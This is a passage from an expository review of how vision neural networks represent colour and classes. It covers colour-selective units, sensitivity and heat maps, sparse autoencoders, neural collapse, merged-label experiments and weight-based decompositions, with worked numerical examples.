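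The two studies also measure the activations differently. De Vries and colleagues trained a new output layer, which can pick out the directions that carry colour and ignore the rest. Nadler and colleagues compared whole activation vectors, so their measure also includes differences unrelated to human colour perception. A network can therefore contain human-like colour categories without placing similar colours close together overall. Consistent with this, *The “super-importance of hue”* also used trained readouts and found that networks, like people, distinguish changes of hue more finely than changes of chroma.

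Flachot trained several networks on more than 450,000 computer-generated scenes to identify an object's surface colour under different lighting. The simplest network was the least accurate, but its internal arrangement of colours was the most similar to human perception, so greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make a network represent colours more as people do.

### Sensitivity maps for each colour channel

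Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, mapped sensitivity to red, green and blue separately. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, raised one channel of one pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and recorded the change in the length of a block's output:

$$s_c(p)=\|B_q(x+\varepsilon e_{c,p})\|-\|B_q(x)\|$$

Here $B_q(x)$ is the list of activations after the $q$-th of the network's five blocks, and $e_{c,p}$ is 1 for channel $c$ at pixel $p$ and 0 elsewhere. For pictures of aeroplanes, the three maps differed clearly after the first block and looked alike after the fourth. Miao and Matveev infer that colour has little influence by then, but say the maps support few firm conclusions.

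Similar maps are weak evidence that the fourth block ignores colour, because the measure depends only on the length of the output. If a colour change turns the activations (3, 4) into (4, 3), the length stays 5 and the measured sensitivity is zero, yet later layers could respond very differently to the two. The maps could also look alike because the same parts of the picture matter in all three channels.

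### Separating mixed units with sparse autoencoders

Many units respond to colour and to something unrelated, so no single index describes them well. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small network, trained on another network's activations, that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction representing one feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. There are usually more features than units, but training allows only a few to be active at once. For example, if a colour border produces the activations (2, 1) in two units and a brightness gradient produces (2, 0), the first unit responds equally to both, but an autoencoder can give each pattern its own direction.

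Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, examined a unit in that network's second layer that earlier attempts had failed to classify. An autoencoder split the unit into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. Gorton presents this as an example and does not estimate how common such units are.

Deeper in the same network, each layer has parallel branches with kernels of different sizes. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) used a sparse autoencoder that keeps the 32 strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. In one of the middle layers, colour features drew largely on the branch with 1 × 1 kernels, while features for animal parts relied more on the 5 × 5 branch. This division makes sense because recognising a colour doesn't require comparing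 neighbouring positions, which a 1 × 1 kernel can't do.

Researchers have also found colour sensitivity in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports a slightly lower share of colour-selective units in CLIP's image network than is usual in object classifiers, and suggests that learning to read text in pictures may have displaced some of them. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) breaks CLIP's weights into pairs of directions and matches each direction with words, without using any images. In one part of the model, the leading pairs included orange with purple and yellow with blue.

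A unit or feature can respond to colour without the network's answer depending on that response. For example, if two units' activations both rise by 1 for yellow and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the increases cancel out. Hermann and Lampinen also showed that networks can carry information they barely use. Flachot and Gegenfurtner came closer to linking colour responses to the answer by finding that images that strongly activated colour-sensitive units were more likely to be misclassified after recolouring. But recolouring an image changes the activations of many units at once, so the errors can't be traced to the colour-sensitive units in particular.

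A direct test would change the feature without changing the image. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers, argues that explanations must allow this kind of controlled intervention. For the yellow-bus unit, a researcher could show the network a yellow bus, set the unit to the activation it has for a greyscale copy, and check whether the network still classifies the image as "bus".

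## Measurements of whether activations group images by class

The strongest images for VGG-19's yellow-sensitive unit all came from the bus class, but this alone doesn't show that the network groups images by class. Activations can group images by class in three separate ways. A single unit can respond to only one class. The activations of a whole layer can form clusters, with images of one class closer to one another than to other images. Or a simple classifier can identify the class from the activations, whether or not they form clusters. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's activations, as Hermann and Lampinen did.

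### Four images and two units

A small example shows that a linear probe can succeed when there are neither class-specific units nor class clusters. Suppose a layer has two units with these activations:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Red van | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| Blue bus | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue van | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Both units respond strongly to the two red vehicles and weakly to the two blue ones, so no threshold on either unit separates buses from vans. The activations cluster by colour, with the red bus 2.8 away from the red van and 8.5 away from the blue bus. But subtracting one unit's activation from the other's gives 2 for both buses and −2 for both vans, so a linear probe classifies all four images correctly.

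A unit that responds to only one class doesn't guarantee that images cluster by class either. Adding a third unit that outputs 1 for buses and 0 for vans increases the distance between the red bus and the red van to only 3, so the images still cluster by colour.

Linear probes can also fit their training images too easily. In a layer with $d$ units, a linear classifier can split $d+1$ images into any two groups, unless their activations all lie on one hyperplane. AlexNet has layers of 4,096 units, so a probe could fit random labels for 4,097 images. A probe's score is therefore informative only on images it wasn't trained on.

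### Single units and random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned whether single units have any special meaning. They wrote a layer's activations for an image $x$ as a vector $\phi(x)$ and looked for the images that made $\phi(x)\cdot v$ largest for a chosen vector $v$. If $v$ selects one unit, these are the images that activate that unit most. A random $v$ instead picks out the images with the largest value of a random weighted sum of all the units' activations.

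In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images that most activated one unit shared a round lower stroke, and the images that most activated random directions in activation space shared similar properties. AlexNet seemed to show the same pattern on ImageNet photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information about meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in the individual units.

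The images were judged by eye, which is a weak test. Similar images tend to have similar activations, so the images with the highest activations along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another in some way.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a measurement. They used images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent of its values. They called the unit a detector for a concept if the overlap between the unit's marked area and the concept's was more than 4 per cent of their combined area.

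They then rotated the activations of the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, which replaced each unit with a random mixture of the original units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the number should have stayed about the same.

Rotating the activation axes does not change the distances between images, and a linear probe can undo the rotation, so the clusters and the probe's best score stay the same. Only the meaning of single units depends on the choice of axes. In the four-image example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees creates a class-specific unit, because the activation along one new axis is the difference between the old activations divided by √2.

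An overlap of 4 per cent is a low threshold for a detector, however. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, used stricter measures on AlexNet. They recorded activations for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, about 720 per class. The most selective units missed many images of their preferred class, responded to many images of other classes, or did both. Units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier work had called object detectors had the same problems.

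Two common measures can hide such errors. One looks at a unit's top 60 images and records the largest share that belongs to a single class. A unit could score 100 per cent on it and respond to only 60 of the 720 images in that class. The other compares the unit's mean activation for the preferred class, $\mu_A$, with its mean for all other images, $\mu_{\text{other}}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\text{other}}}$$

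Suppose a unit outputs 10 for a tenth of the lamps and for a hundredth of all other images, and 0 otherwise. Its mean output is 1 for lamps and 0.1 for other images, which gives a high selectivity of 0.82. But the unit misses 90 per cent of the lamps, and only about 1 in 100 of the images that activate it shows a lamp. Gale and colleagues prefer informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is only 0.09 for this unit.

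Class-specific units can occur in other networks. Gale and colleagues describe earlier work on networks that remember sequences of words, in which some units responded to only one letter. These units appeared when the networks had to hold several words in memory at once, but not when they were trained on one word at a time.

In larger and newer models, some units become more selective while most remain mixed. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared units across pairs of separately trained models. They counted two units as shared if each was the other's most strongly correlated unit in the opposite model. In vision models with up to 5 billion weights, the number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, going from 40,000 to 600,000 units multiplies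 the number of shared units by about five but cuts their proportion of the total by two thirds. The shared units were also more selective in larger models. Untrained networks had few shared units and showed no such growth.

Directions chosen by training can also be more meaningful than units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) found that randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder were easier to interpret and more specific than randomly chosen units in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. This doesn't support Szegedy and colleagues' claim about random directions, because an autoencoder searches for directions that are seldom active.

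### Colours and broad groups before classes

In early layers, units mostly group images by properties that many classes share. Bau and colleagues found that colour and texture detectors dominated AlexNet's first two layers, and that the fifth had more detectors for objects and parts. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, by Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), describes the four units in a middle layer of GoogLeNet that are most relevant to strawberries. One responds to red objects, two to dotted or bumpy objects, and one to triangular natural objects. None is specific to strawberries, but together they identify the fruit. Unripe strawberries and greyscale pictures of strawberries do not activate the red unit, and the network often misclassifies them.

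Other units group largely unrelated things. Alsallakh and colleagues found units that responded both to vehicles in a certain pose and to mammals.

Networks learn broad groups before they learn individual classes. After one pass through ImageNet, AlexNet confused natural objects with manufactured ones much less often than it confused classes within each group. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, measured this in newer networks. They sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 398 animals, 522 artefacts and 80 others, and counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right group. ResNet-50 reached 95 per cent of its best score on these groups after 6 passes. It needed 64 passes to do the same for random groups of the same sizes, so the early success isn't just a result of having fewer groups to choose from.

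The two studies disagree about which layers separate broad groups of classes. Alsallakh and colleagues trained linear probes on each layer and found that early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the output did. Malashin and colleagues found that probes on later layers were consistently better for both broad groups and single classes, and that no intermediate layer came close to the top layers. The studies used different networks and different groups, so the result for early layers may not hold generally. Both found that later layers are needed to separate similar classes.

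Malashin and colleagues also tested whether the distances between classes in a network match those in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They first transformed the activations to even out their density. In the top layers of ResNet-50, the correlation between the two sets of distances rose quickly during the first five passes through the training data, peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined.

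### Boundaries between activations

Distances between activations do not show how later layers will process them. Each ReLU unit in a later layer is active on one side of a boundary in activation space and inactive on the other. Together, these boundaries divide the space into regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the rest of the network acts as a single linear function plus a constant.

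Black, Sharkey and colleagues measured where these boundaries lie in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). For each image, they recorded which units in later layers were active. They then counted the units that were active for only one of two images, and divided this count by the distance between the two images' activation vectors.

The four-image example shows why this measure can group images by class even when distances group them by colour. Suppose the next layer contains the unit ReLU(unit 1 − unit 2), which is active for both buses and inactive for both vans. Its boundary separates the red bus from the red van, although they are only 2.8 apart. No boundary separates the two buses, which are 8.5 apart.

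In InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew in layers closer to the output. In an untrained network, boundaries were no denser between classes than within them, so training must have produced the difference.

Black and colleagues also expected a network's predicted class to change mainly where boundaries are dense. But when they multiplied an activation vector by larger and larger numbers, the predicted class often changed in regions with few boundaries. Boundaries therefore only partly follow differences in meaning.

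### Neural collapse in the last layer

Late in training, the last hidden layer often forms much tighter clusters than earlier layers do. In neural collapse, the activations of all training images with the same label converge to nearly one point. Once the overall average is subtracted, the average activations for the different labels also become equally long and equally far apart. With five labels, the angle between any two of these averages is about 104 degrees. The output weights line up with the averages, so the network in effect chooses the label with the nearest average.

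Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, measure the tightness of the clusters with a standard formula:

$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac1C\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

$C$ is the number of labels. $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around the average for their own label, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance matrix of the label averages around the overall average. $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions in which the label averages differ and is zero along all others. $\mathrm{NC}_1$ is zero under full collapse. With a single unit, it is the variance within labels divided by the variance between them, and then by $C$. If one label has activations of 9 and 11 and the other has −9 and −11, these variances are 1 and 100, so $\mathrm{NC}_1$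 is 0.005.

An $\mathrm{NC}_1$ of zero doesn't always mean full collapse, because the formula doesn't count variation within a class at right angles to the differences between class averages. In the four-image example, the averages for buses and vans differ only along the direction (1, −1), and images within each class differ only along (1, 1), so $\mathrm{NC}_1$ is exactly zero even though the two buses are 8.5 apart.

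Real models can retain variation within a class. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match pictures of organisms with their taxonomic names. After extensive training, its activations still reflected differences in appearance within a species, in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The paper attributes this partly to the names, which place related species close together instead of equally far apart.

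Ordinary classifiers don't always show neural collapse either. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that it is well documented but standard training does not enforce it. Researchers also disagree about whether it extends beyond the training images. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found it only on those images and another that found it on test images and even on new classes.

Most proofs of neural collapse assume that training can set the last-layer activations to any values, so they ignore the input images. In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) took the images into account. They studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and very small starting weights, trained for an unlimited time in infinitely small steps. They assumed that the cosine similarity between any two inputs is positive if they share a label and negative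 otherwise.

Under these and some further technical conditions, the hidden activations for each label collapse to a single direction instead of a point. For example, two images with the same label might produce the activations (2, 4) and (3, 6), which differ in strength but not in proportion. The directions for different labels end up at right angles because ReLU activations can't be negative. Early in training, each unit turns towards the inputs of one label, which separates the labels. The preference for a large margin then makes the activations within each label point in the same direction.

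Raw photographs meet neither the condition on cosines nor the orthogonality condition for feature averaging. Subtracting the average image helps with both conditions for handwritten digits. But an arbitrary label such as "aeroplane or dog" would probably still violate the cosine condition, because it covers inputs that have little in common.

### Ten classes under five labels

Yang and colleagues used such arbitrary labels to separate the influence of the labels from that of the images. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: aeroplane and dog, car and frog, bird and horse, cat and ship, deer and truck. They trained an 18-layer ResNet from random weights using only the five merged labels.

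To test whether the last-layer activations depend on the labels, the images or both, Yang and colleagues calculated the average squared distance between the activations of images from every pair of original classes, and of images within each class. If the labels alone determined the activations, aeroplanes would be as close to dogs as to other aeroplanes. If the images alone determined them, the ten original classes would form ten separate clusters.

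Early in training, images of the same original class moved close together, while the two original classes that shared each label stayed apart. After the network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training images, the two classes in each pair also moved together, leaving five main clusters. $\mathrm{NC}_1$ fell as neural collapse predicts. But even after 1,000 passes through the data, images were still closer to others of their original class than to images of the class they were paired with.

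To find out how much information the remaining difference contained, Yang and colleagues tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels:

1. They used t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points together, to reduce the activations to two dimensions.
2. They split the points under each merged label into two clusters, which gave ten new labels.
3. They trained a linear probe on the original activations, using these ten labels.

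The probe classified more than 93 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about the same as an 18-layer ResNet trained on all ten labels. If the activations had collapsed completely, the probe could not have distinguished the two classes in each pair, and its accuracy would have been at most about 50 per cent.

The researchers told the clustering method to look for two groups under each label, and they matched the new labels with the original classes in whichever way gave the highest score. Both steps used some extra information. The matching only supplies names for the groups, but the number of groups matters more because a researcher with an ordinary dataset wouldn't know how many subclasses each label covers. t-SNE can also make small gaps look large, so its pictures don't show how far apart the clusters are. The probe's score avoids this problem because the probe used the original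 activations.

### Averaged units and separate subclasses

This result is consistent with feature averaging, in which every unit responds about equally to all the subclasses under its label, because small differences can persist inside a cluster that seems to have collapsed. For example, two units might output (10.1, 9.9) for dogs and (9.9, 10.1) for aeroplanes, which share a label, and (0, 0) for images with another label. Dogs and aeroplanes are then only 0.28 apart, while both are 14.1 away from the other label. Each unit responds about equally to both subclasses, but subtracting the second unit's output from the first still distinguishes them, giving 0.2 for dogs and −0.2 for aeroplanes.

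A population of units can also separate subclasses that no single unit separates. Suppose the activations of two units rise and fall together by up to 1 from image to image, but the difference between them is 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other. That difference separates dogs from aeroplanes, even though neither unit does so alone.

Li and colleagues' theorem allows such differences because it requires each unit's weights only to be close to the average. If every unit had exactly the average weights, the subclass information would be lost. For ten clusters and 3,072 inputs, the noise in an example typically changes an averaged unit's activation by about 4 per cent, which could hide a small difference between subclasses. But units with the same label have nearly the same weights, so the noise changes their activations together, and comparing the units removes most of it. The theorem does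 not show that the remaining differences identify the subclasses.

Yang and colleagues analysed their own small network, which differs from Li and colleagues' network mainly in its activation function, and proved that subclasses stay separate in it.

| | Li and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $k$ noisy clusters with orthogonal centres | Four noisy clusters with orthogonal centres |
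| Labels | Two, each covering a sizeable share of the clusters | Two, each covering two clusters |
| Activation function | ReLU | Cubic near zero, linear further out |
| Output weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Loss | Logistic | Linear in the output |
| Training examples | At least of order $k^7$ | Far fewer than the cube root of the number of inputs |
| Result | Each unit averages the clusters under its label | Activations differ far more between clusters than within them |

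The activation function can explain the opposite results. Near zero, Yang and colleagues' units output $z^3/3$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of the inputs, so the slope is $z^2$. If a unit starts with a sum of 0.2 for dogs and 0.1 for aeroplanes, the slopes are 0.04 and 0.01. The unit then learns from dogs four times as fast, and the gap between its responses to the two widens. With a ReLU, both slopes are 1, so neither subclass has this advantage. Min and Vidal's altered activation function favours the nearer subclass in a similar way.

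Neither theorem describes the ResNet in the merged-label experiment. The ResNet uses ReLUs, as in Li and colleagues' theory, but it has many layers, and the lower ones can separate aeroplanes from dogs before the last layer brings them together. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test examined the weights of a small network added on top of a trained one, whereas Yang and colleagues examined the activations of a complete network. The results of the two experiments can therefore both be correct.

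### Which subclasses stay apart

The similarity of the images affects which subclasses a network keeps separate. Yang and colleagues trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-100 with its 20 official broad labels, each covering five related classes. Under one vehicle label, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. When they merged the 100 classes at random instead, the classes under each label were much easier to tell apart.

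Labels can also create groups that have no basis in the images. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split the images in each CIFAR-10 class between two labels. The activations first moved towards ten clusters, one for each real class. Later, the 20 labels also affected the distances between activations, though the ten real classes remained visible.

When trained on the five merged labels, ResNet and DenseNet kept the original classes apart, but VGG did not. The degree of separation also depended on the learning rate and the strength of weight decay. The 93 per cent result therefore doesn't show that every classifier keeps subclasses apart.

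How activations group images depends on the training labels, the similarity of the images, the layer and the length of training. None of these guarantees that the groups match human categories. The same ResNet design kept aeroplanes apart from dogs even when they shared a label, but mixed bicycles with motorcycles, which people name separately.

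## What these findings mean for explanations of activations

A unit that computes red plus green minus blue responds strongly to school buses, lemons and yellow road lines. Researchers often name a unit after the images that activate it most, so this unit's name would depend on which yellow objects are in their dataset. Heat maps, and methods that split a layer's activations into features, can mislead in related ways.

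### Naming a unit after its top images

For the mustard pixel (200, 180, 40), the unit outputs 200 + 180 − 40 = 340. Suppose every yellow object in the dataset has this colour. The top images will mostly show buses if the dataset contains traffic photographs, and lemons if it contains pictures of groceries. To decide whether to name the unit after the colour or the object, a researcher has to separate the two, for example by rotating a bus's channels to turn it violet. The table compares the output expected under each name with the unit's actual output.

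| Name | Yellow bus | Violet bus | Lemon | Plain yellow card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "School bus" | High | High | Low | Low |
| "Lemon" | Low | Low | High | Low |
| "Yellow" | High | Low | High | High |
| Actual activation | 340 | 20 | 340 | 340 |

"Yellow" is the best label for this unit, but it isn't quite accurate either. The unit outputs 255 for pure white and only 170 for a school bus in shade at half the brightness, (100, 90, 20), so it responds more to a sunlit white van than to the shaded bus. The images with the highest activations would not show this, so researchers also need to look at images with moderate activations.

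Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that in a real network too, the name a unit gets depends on the dataset. They used Bau and colleagues' overlap method to name 123 units of a scene classifier, once with images from the ADE20k collection and once with images from the Pascal collection. The two names were very different for 60 of the units. One unit was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Such a unit might respond to both things, but the name from one collection usually fell below the method's 4 per cent threshold in the other.

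The same problem affected directions in activation space. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues used both collections in turn to find a direction that separated images with the concept from images without it. The two directions usually identified the concept well, but they were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine below 0.1. The researchers suspect that differences in the collections' contents are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k ones.

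More images don't help if the same features appear together in all of them. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives the example of a unit that may recognise planes or only planes in the sky. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) tests a proposed name by generating new images of the concept and counting how many strongly activate the unit. The test would probably confirm the wrong name for the yellow unit, because image generators usually draw school buses in yellow. It also needs buses in other colours and yellow things that aren't buses.

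Researchers need to compare generated images with other generated images. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) found that units tend to respond less to generated images than to real ones. In one comparison, the real image produced the higher activation in 68 per cent of pairs. If a unit responds less to a generated blue bus than to a photograph of a yellow one, the reason may be that the blue bus is generated rather than that it is blue.

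### Heat maps that merge the channels

A heat map marks the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed one from the derivative of the class score $f$ and kept only the largest value among the three channels:

$$M(p)=\max_c\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_c(p)}\right|$$

Two networks with gradients of (0.7, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7, 0.2) at a pixel therefore get the same value, 0.7. These gradients are the final weights of the two linear models that learned pure yellow from different random starts. If only an output above 0.5 counts as "yellow", removing red makes only the first model fail, and removing green makes only the second fail. Adding up the three gradients doesn't distinguish the models either, because both sums are 1.2.

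Taking absolute values also hides the difference between colour and brightness. The gradients (1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1) produce the same map, although the first belongs to the yellow unit and the second to one that measures brightness. Merging does little harm if the map is used to locate an object, as Simonyan and colleagues used theirs, but a merged map can't support a claim about colour.

The simplest remedy is to draw a separate map for each channel and keep the signs. These maps still describe only tiny changes, so they can miss a channel that serves as a backup for another. Other methods replace pixel values entirely.

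Wagner and colleagues did this when they compared school buses with minivans. They gave each channel at each pixel its own value between 0 and 1 in a mask $m$, and chose the mask to minimise

$$\varphi(m\cdot x)+\lambda\sum_{c,p}m_c(p)$$

The first term is small if the network's answer stays the same after masking, and the second penalises every value the mask keeps. The mask replaces each removed value with the average for its channel.

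A mask this flexible can create false evidence. Wagner and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs by trying to produce explanations for a class that was not in the picture. Without safeguards, they succeeded every time on all four networks. They then blocked changes that would make any unit more active than it was for the original photograph, and the success rate fell to 0.2 per cent for one network and zero for the others. The colours in an explanation still need checking, because replacing only the blue value of a white pixel with the average blue value turns the pixel pale yellow. For buses, they checked the colours by swapping channels.

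Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, use only the network's inputs and outputs. They cover random parts of an image with red, green, blue, white or black patches, and make 8,000 such copies. The map for colour $k$ is

$$S_k(p)=\mathbb E[f\mid p\text{ covered in colour }k]-\mathbb E[f\mid p\text{ uncovered}]$$

If covering part of an image lowers the score whatever colour is used, the shape or texture there probably matters. If only some colours lower the score, the original colour matters. On one road sign, covering the white arrow lowered the score with every colour, while covering the rim in blue or green raised it. Two standard heat-map methods did not show this sensitivity to colour. On ImageNet photographs, the five maps usually looked much alike, and Hatakeyama and colleagues conclude that the network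 relied more on texture for those images.

Separate maps can also reveal preferences left over from earlier training. Molnár, Szabó and Horváth (2025), in *Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation*, studied networks that outline structures in brain tissue. The red, green and blue channels hold three neighbouring grey slices, and the network outlines structures in the middle one, so the two outer slices should matter about equally.

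In networks pretrained on ImageNet, the heat maps for the two outer slices differed by 30.6 on a measure of distance between distributions. When Molnár and colleagues started all three channels with the pretrained green weights, the difference fell to 0.3. The outlines overlapped with the correct ones almost equally well in both cases (0.936 and 0.935). A biologist who read the first set of maps as evidence about the tissue would have mistaken an effect of pretraining on colour photographs for a property of the tissue.

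Adding colour to data can change a heat map without adding information. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026), researchers coloured heart recordings according to a fixed rule. The paper suggests that coloured traces suit a network pretrained on photographs better than black ones. If so, arbitrary colours should give part of the same benefit, and a grey trace copied into all three channels should give none.

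### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, think that analysing one layer's activations by themselves may be a mistake. They distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in those numbers, from features of the model, which its later layers actually use. The argument has four premises:

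1. Activations are calculated from the input, so they retain patterns in the data whether or not the network uses them.
2. Clustering methods and ordinary sparse autoencoders look for a compact description of the activations. They receive no information about what later layers do with them.
3. The most compact description may differ from the one that later layers use.
4. Calculations leave by-products. If ten ReLU units together approximate the square of a number, the next layer may read only one weighted sum of their activations, and the other nine independent directions have no effect.

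So a method can describe the activations well and still miss the model's features. The argument doesn't prove that this always happens.

Two earlier results support the first premise. Hermann and Lampinen could identify colour perfectly from the activations of untrained networks, which had not learned to use it. Aeroplanes and dogs also remained distinguishable in the activations of a ResNet trained on merged labels, although its answer didn't depend on the difference.

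The red and blue buses and vans from the previous section illustrate the third premise. A sparse autoencoder could describe them with four features, "red bus", "red van", "blue bus" and "blue van", with one active at a time. It could also use "red", "blue", "bus" and "van", with two active at a time. Training favours the first description because it has fewer active features. But a later unit that subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 uses only the distinction between buses and vans.

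Defenders of activation-based methods reply that composite features can still be useful. Researchers can work out the effect of "red" from the effects of "red bus" and "red van", and people may find either description easy to understand. Critics answer that the same is true of the raw units, which contain all the information, and that the whole task is to find the right way to combine them.

Autoencoder training doesn't always favour composites, either. If a layer represents three colours and three shapes at once, listing every pair takes nine active features, while listing colours and shapes separately takes six. The separate description is more compact, but this still doesn't show that the network uses it.

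Researchers can also change a feature and see whether the output changes. This can show that the network ignores a pattern, but it may not identify the right description, because changing a direction close to the true one will also affect the output.

Later experiments on language models strengthened the critics' case. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both trained and randomised models. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and randomised models. However, features in randomised models tended to respond to one or a few specific words or word fragments, while those in trained models became less tied to specific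 words or fragments in later layers.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead randomised parts of the autoencoder, either fixing some of its weights at random values or keeping them close to their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Successful edits therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

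Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. It recovered nearly all of the features when they were equally common, so autoencoders don't always fail in this way.

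Colour features can be hard to isolate because some always occur with other features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate such features without further assumptions. If every bus in the data is yellow and nothing else is, "yellow" and "bus" will look like one feature, even if the network would respond differently to a blue bus.

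### Looking at the weights as well

One response is to decompose the weights, which determine what the network does with its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method for splitting the weights into components. The components should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursues the same three aims in a different way.

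*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes how these components, each of the form $uv^\top$, act on activations. Each component of a weight matrix reads the number $v\cdot x$ from the activations $x$ and writes a multiple of $u$ to the next layer. In the example with buses and vans, the later unit reads the direction $v=(1,-1)$. Changing the colour from blue to red adds 6 to both activations and leaves $v\cdot x$ unchanged, so the weights show that colour does not affect this unit.

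*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops the approach further for language models. But researchers can't tell from the weights alone what a direction represents. They have to show the network pictures to learn that the direction (1, −1) separates buses from vans. Similarly, the same kernel computes red minus blue or blue minus red, depending on the order in which a program loads the colour channels.

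### Does every feature have a meaning people can read?

The strong feature hypothesis holds that a network represents everything it computes with as directions in activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If so, a complete list of features would completely describe the network. The weaker claim that networks represent many properties as directions has much better support.

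One objection is that the world doesn't divide neatly into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one feature or a hundred, one for each breed, and a large enough autoencoder could give every training image its own feature. Some steps in a calculation also have no meaning outside it. For example, a program may count how often it has repeated a step, and nothing in its input or output corresponds to that count.

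A network may also follow a rule without representing it anywhere. A chess program can choose a good move through a long search of possible games, with no single number that represents the reason. In an image classifier, many small responses to edges and colours could together distinguish buses from vans without any "bus" feature. Even if the network does use a bus feature to recognise buses, saying so doesn't explain how that feature detects them.

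Critics of these objections point out that few researchers may hold the hypothesis in its strongest form. They also see a reason to expect directions, since if a layer has to make a yes-or-no decision with a flat boundary, the direction at right angles to the boundary represents that decision. It is also hard to design an experiment that distinguishes a feature people can't understand from a calculation that doesn't use features at all.

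Colour is a simple case against requiring one direction for each property. Hue forms a circle, so a single number that runs from low to high can't represent it without a break. Two directions can represent the whole circle, and people can still understand the result. People can therefore explain a network even if it doesn't fit the strong hypothesis that each property has one direction.

### Why an explanation may not carry over to another copy

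Results from the maze-running agents suggest that a claim such as "this network recognises yellow lines by their red values" can be true of one trained copy and false of another. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) notes that models with nearly the same accuracy can give different answers to the same test example.

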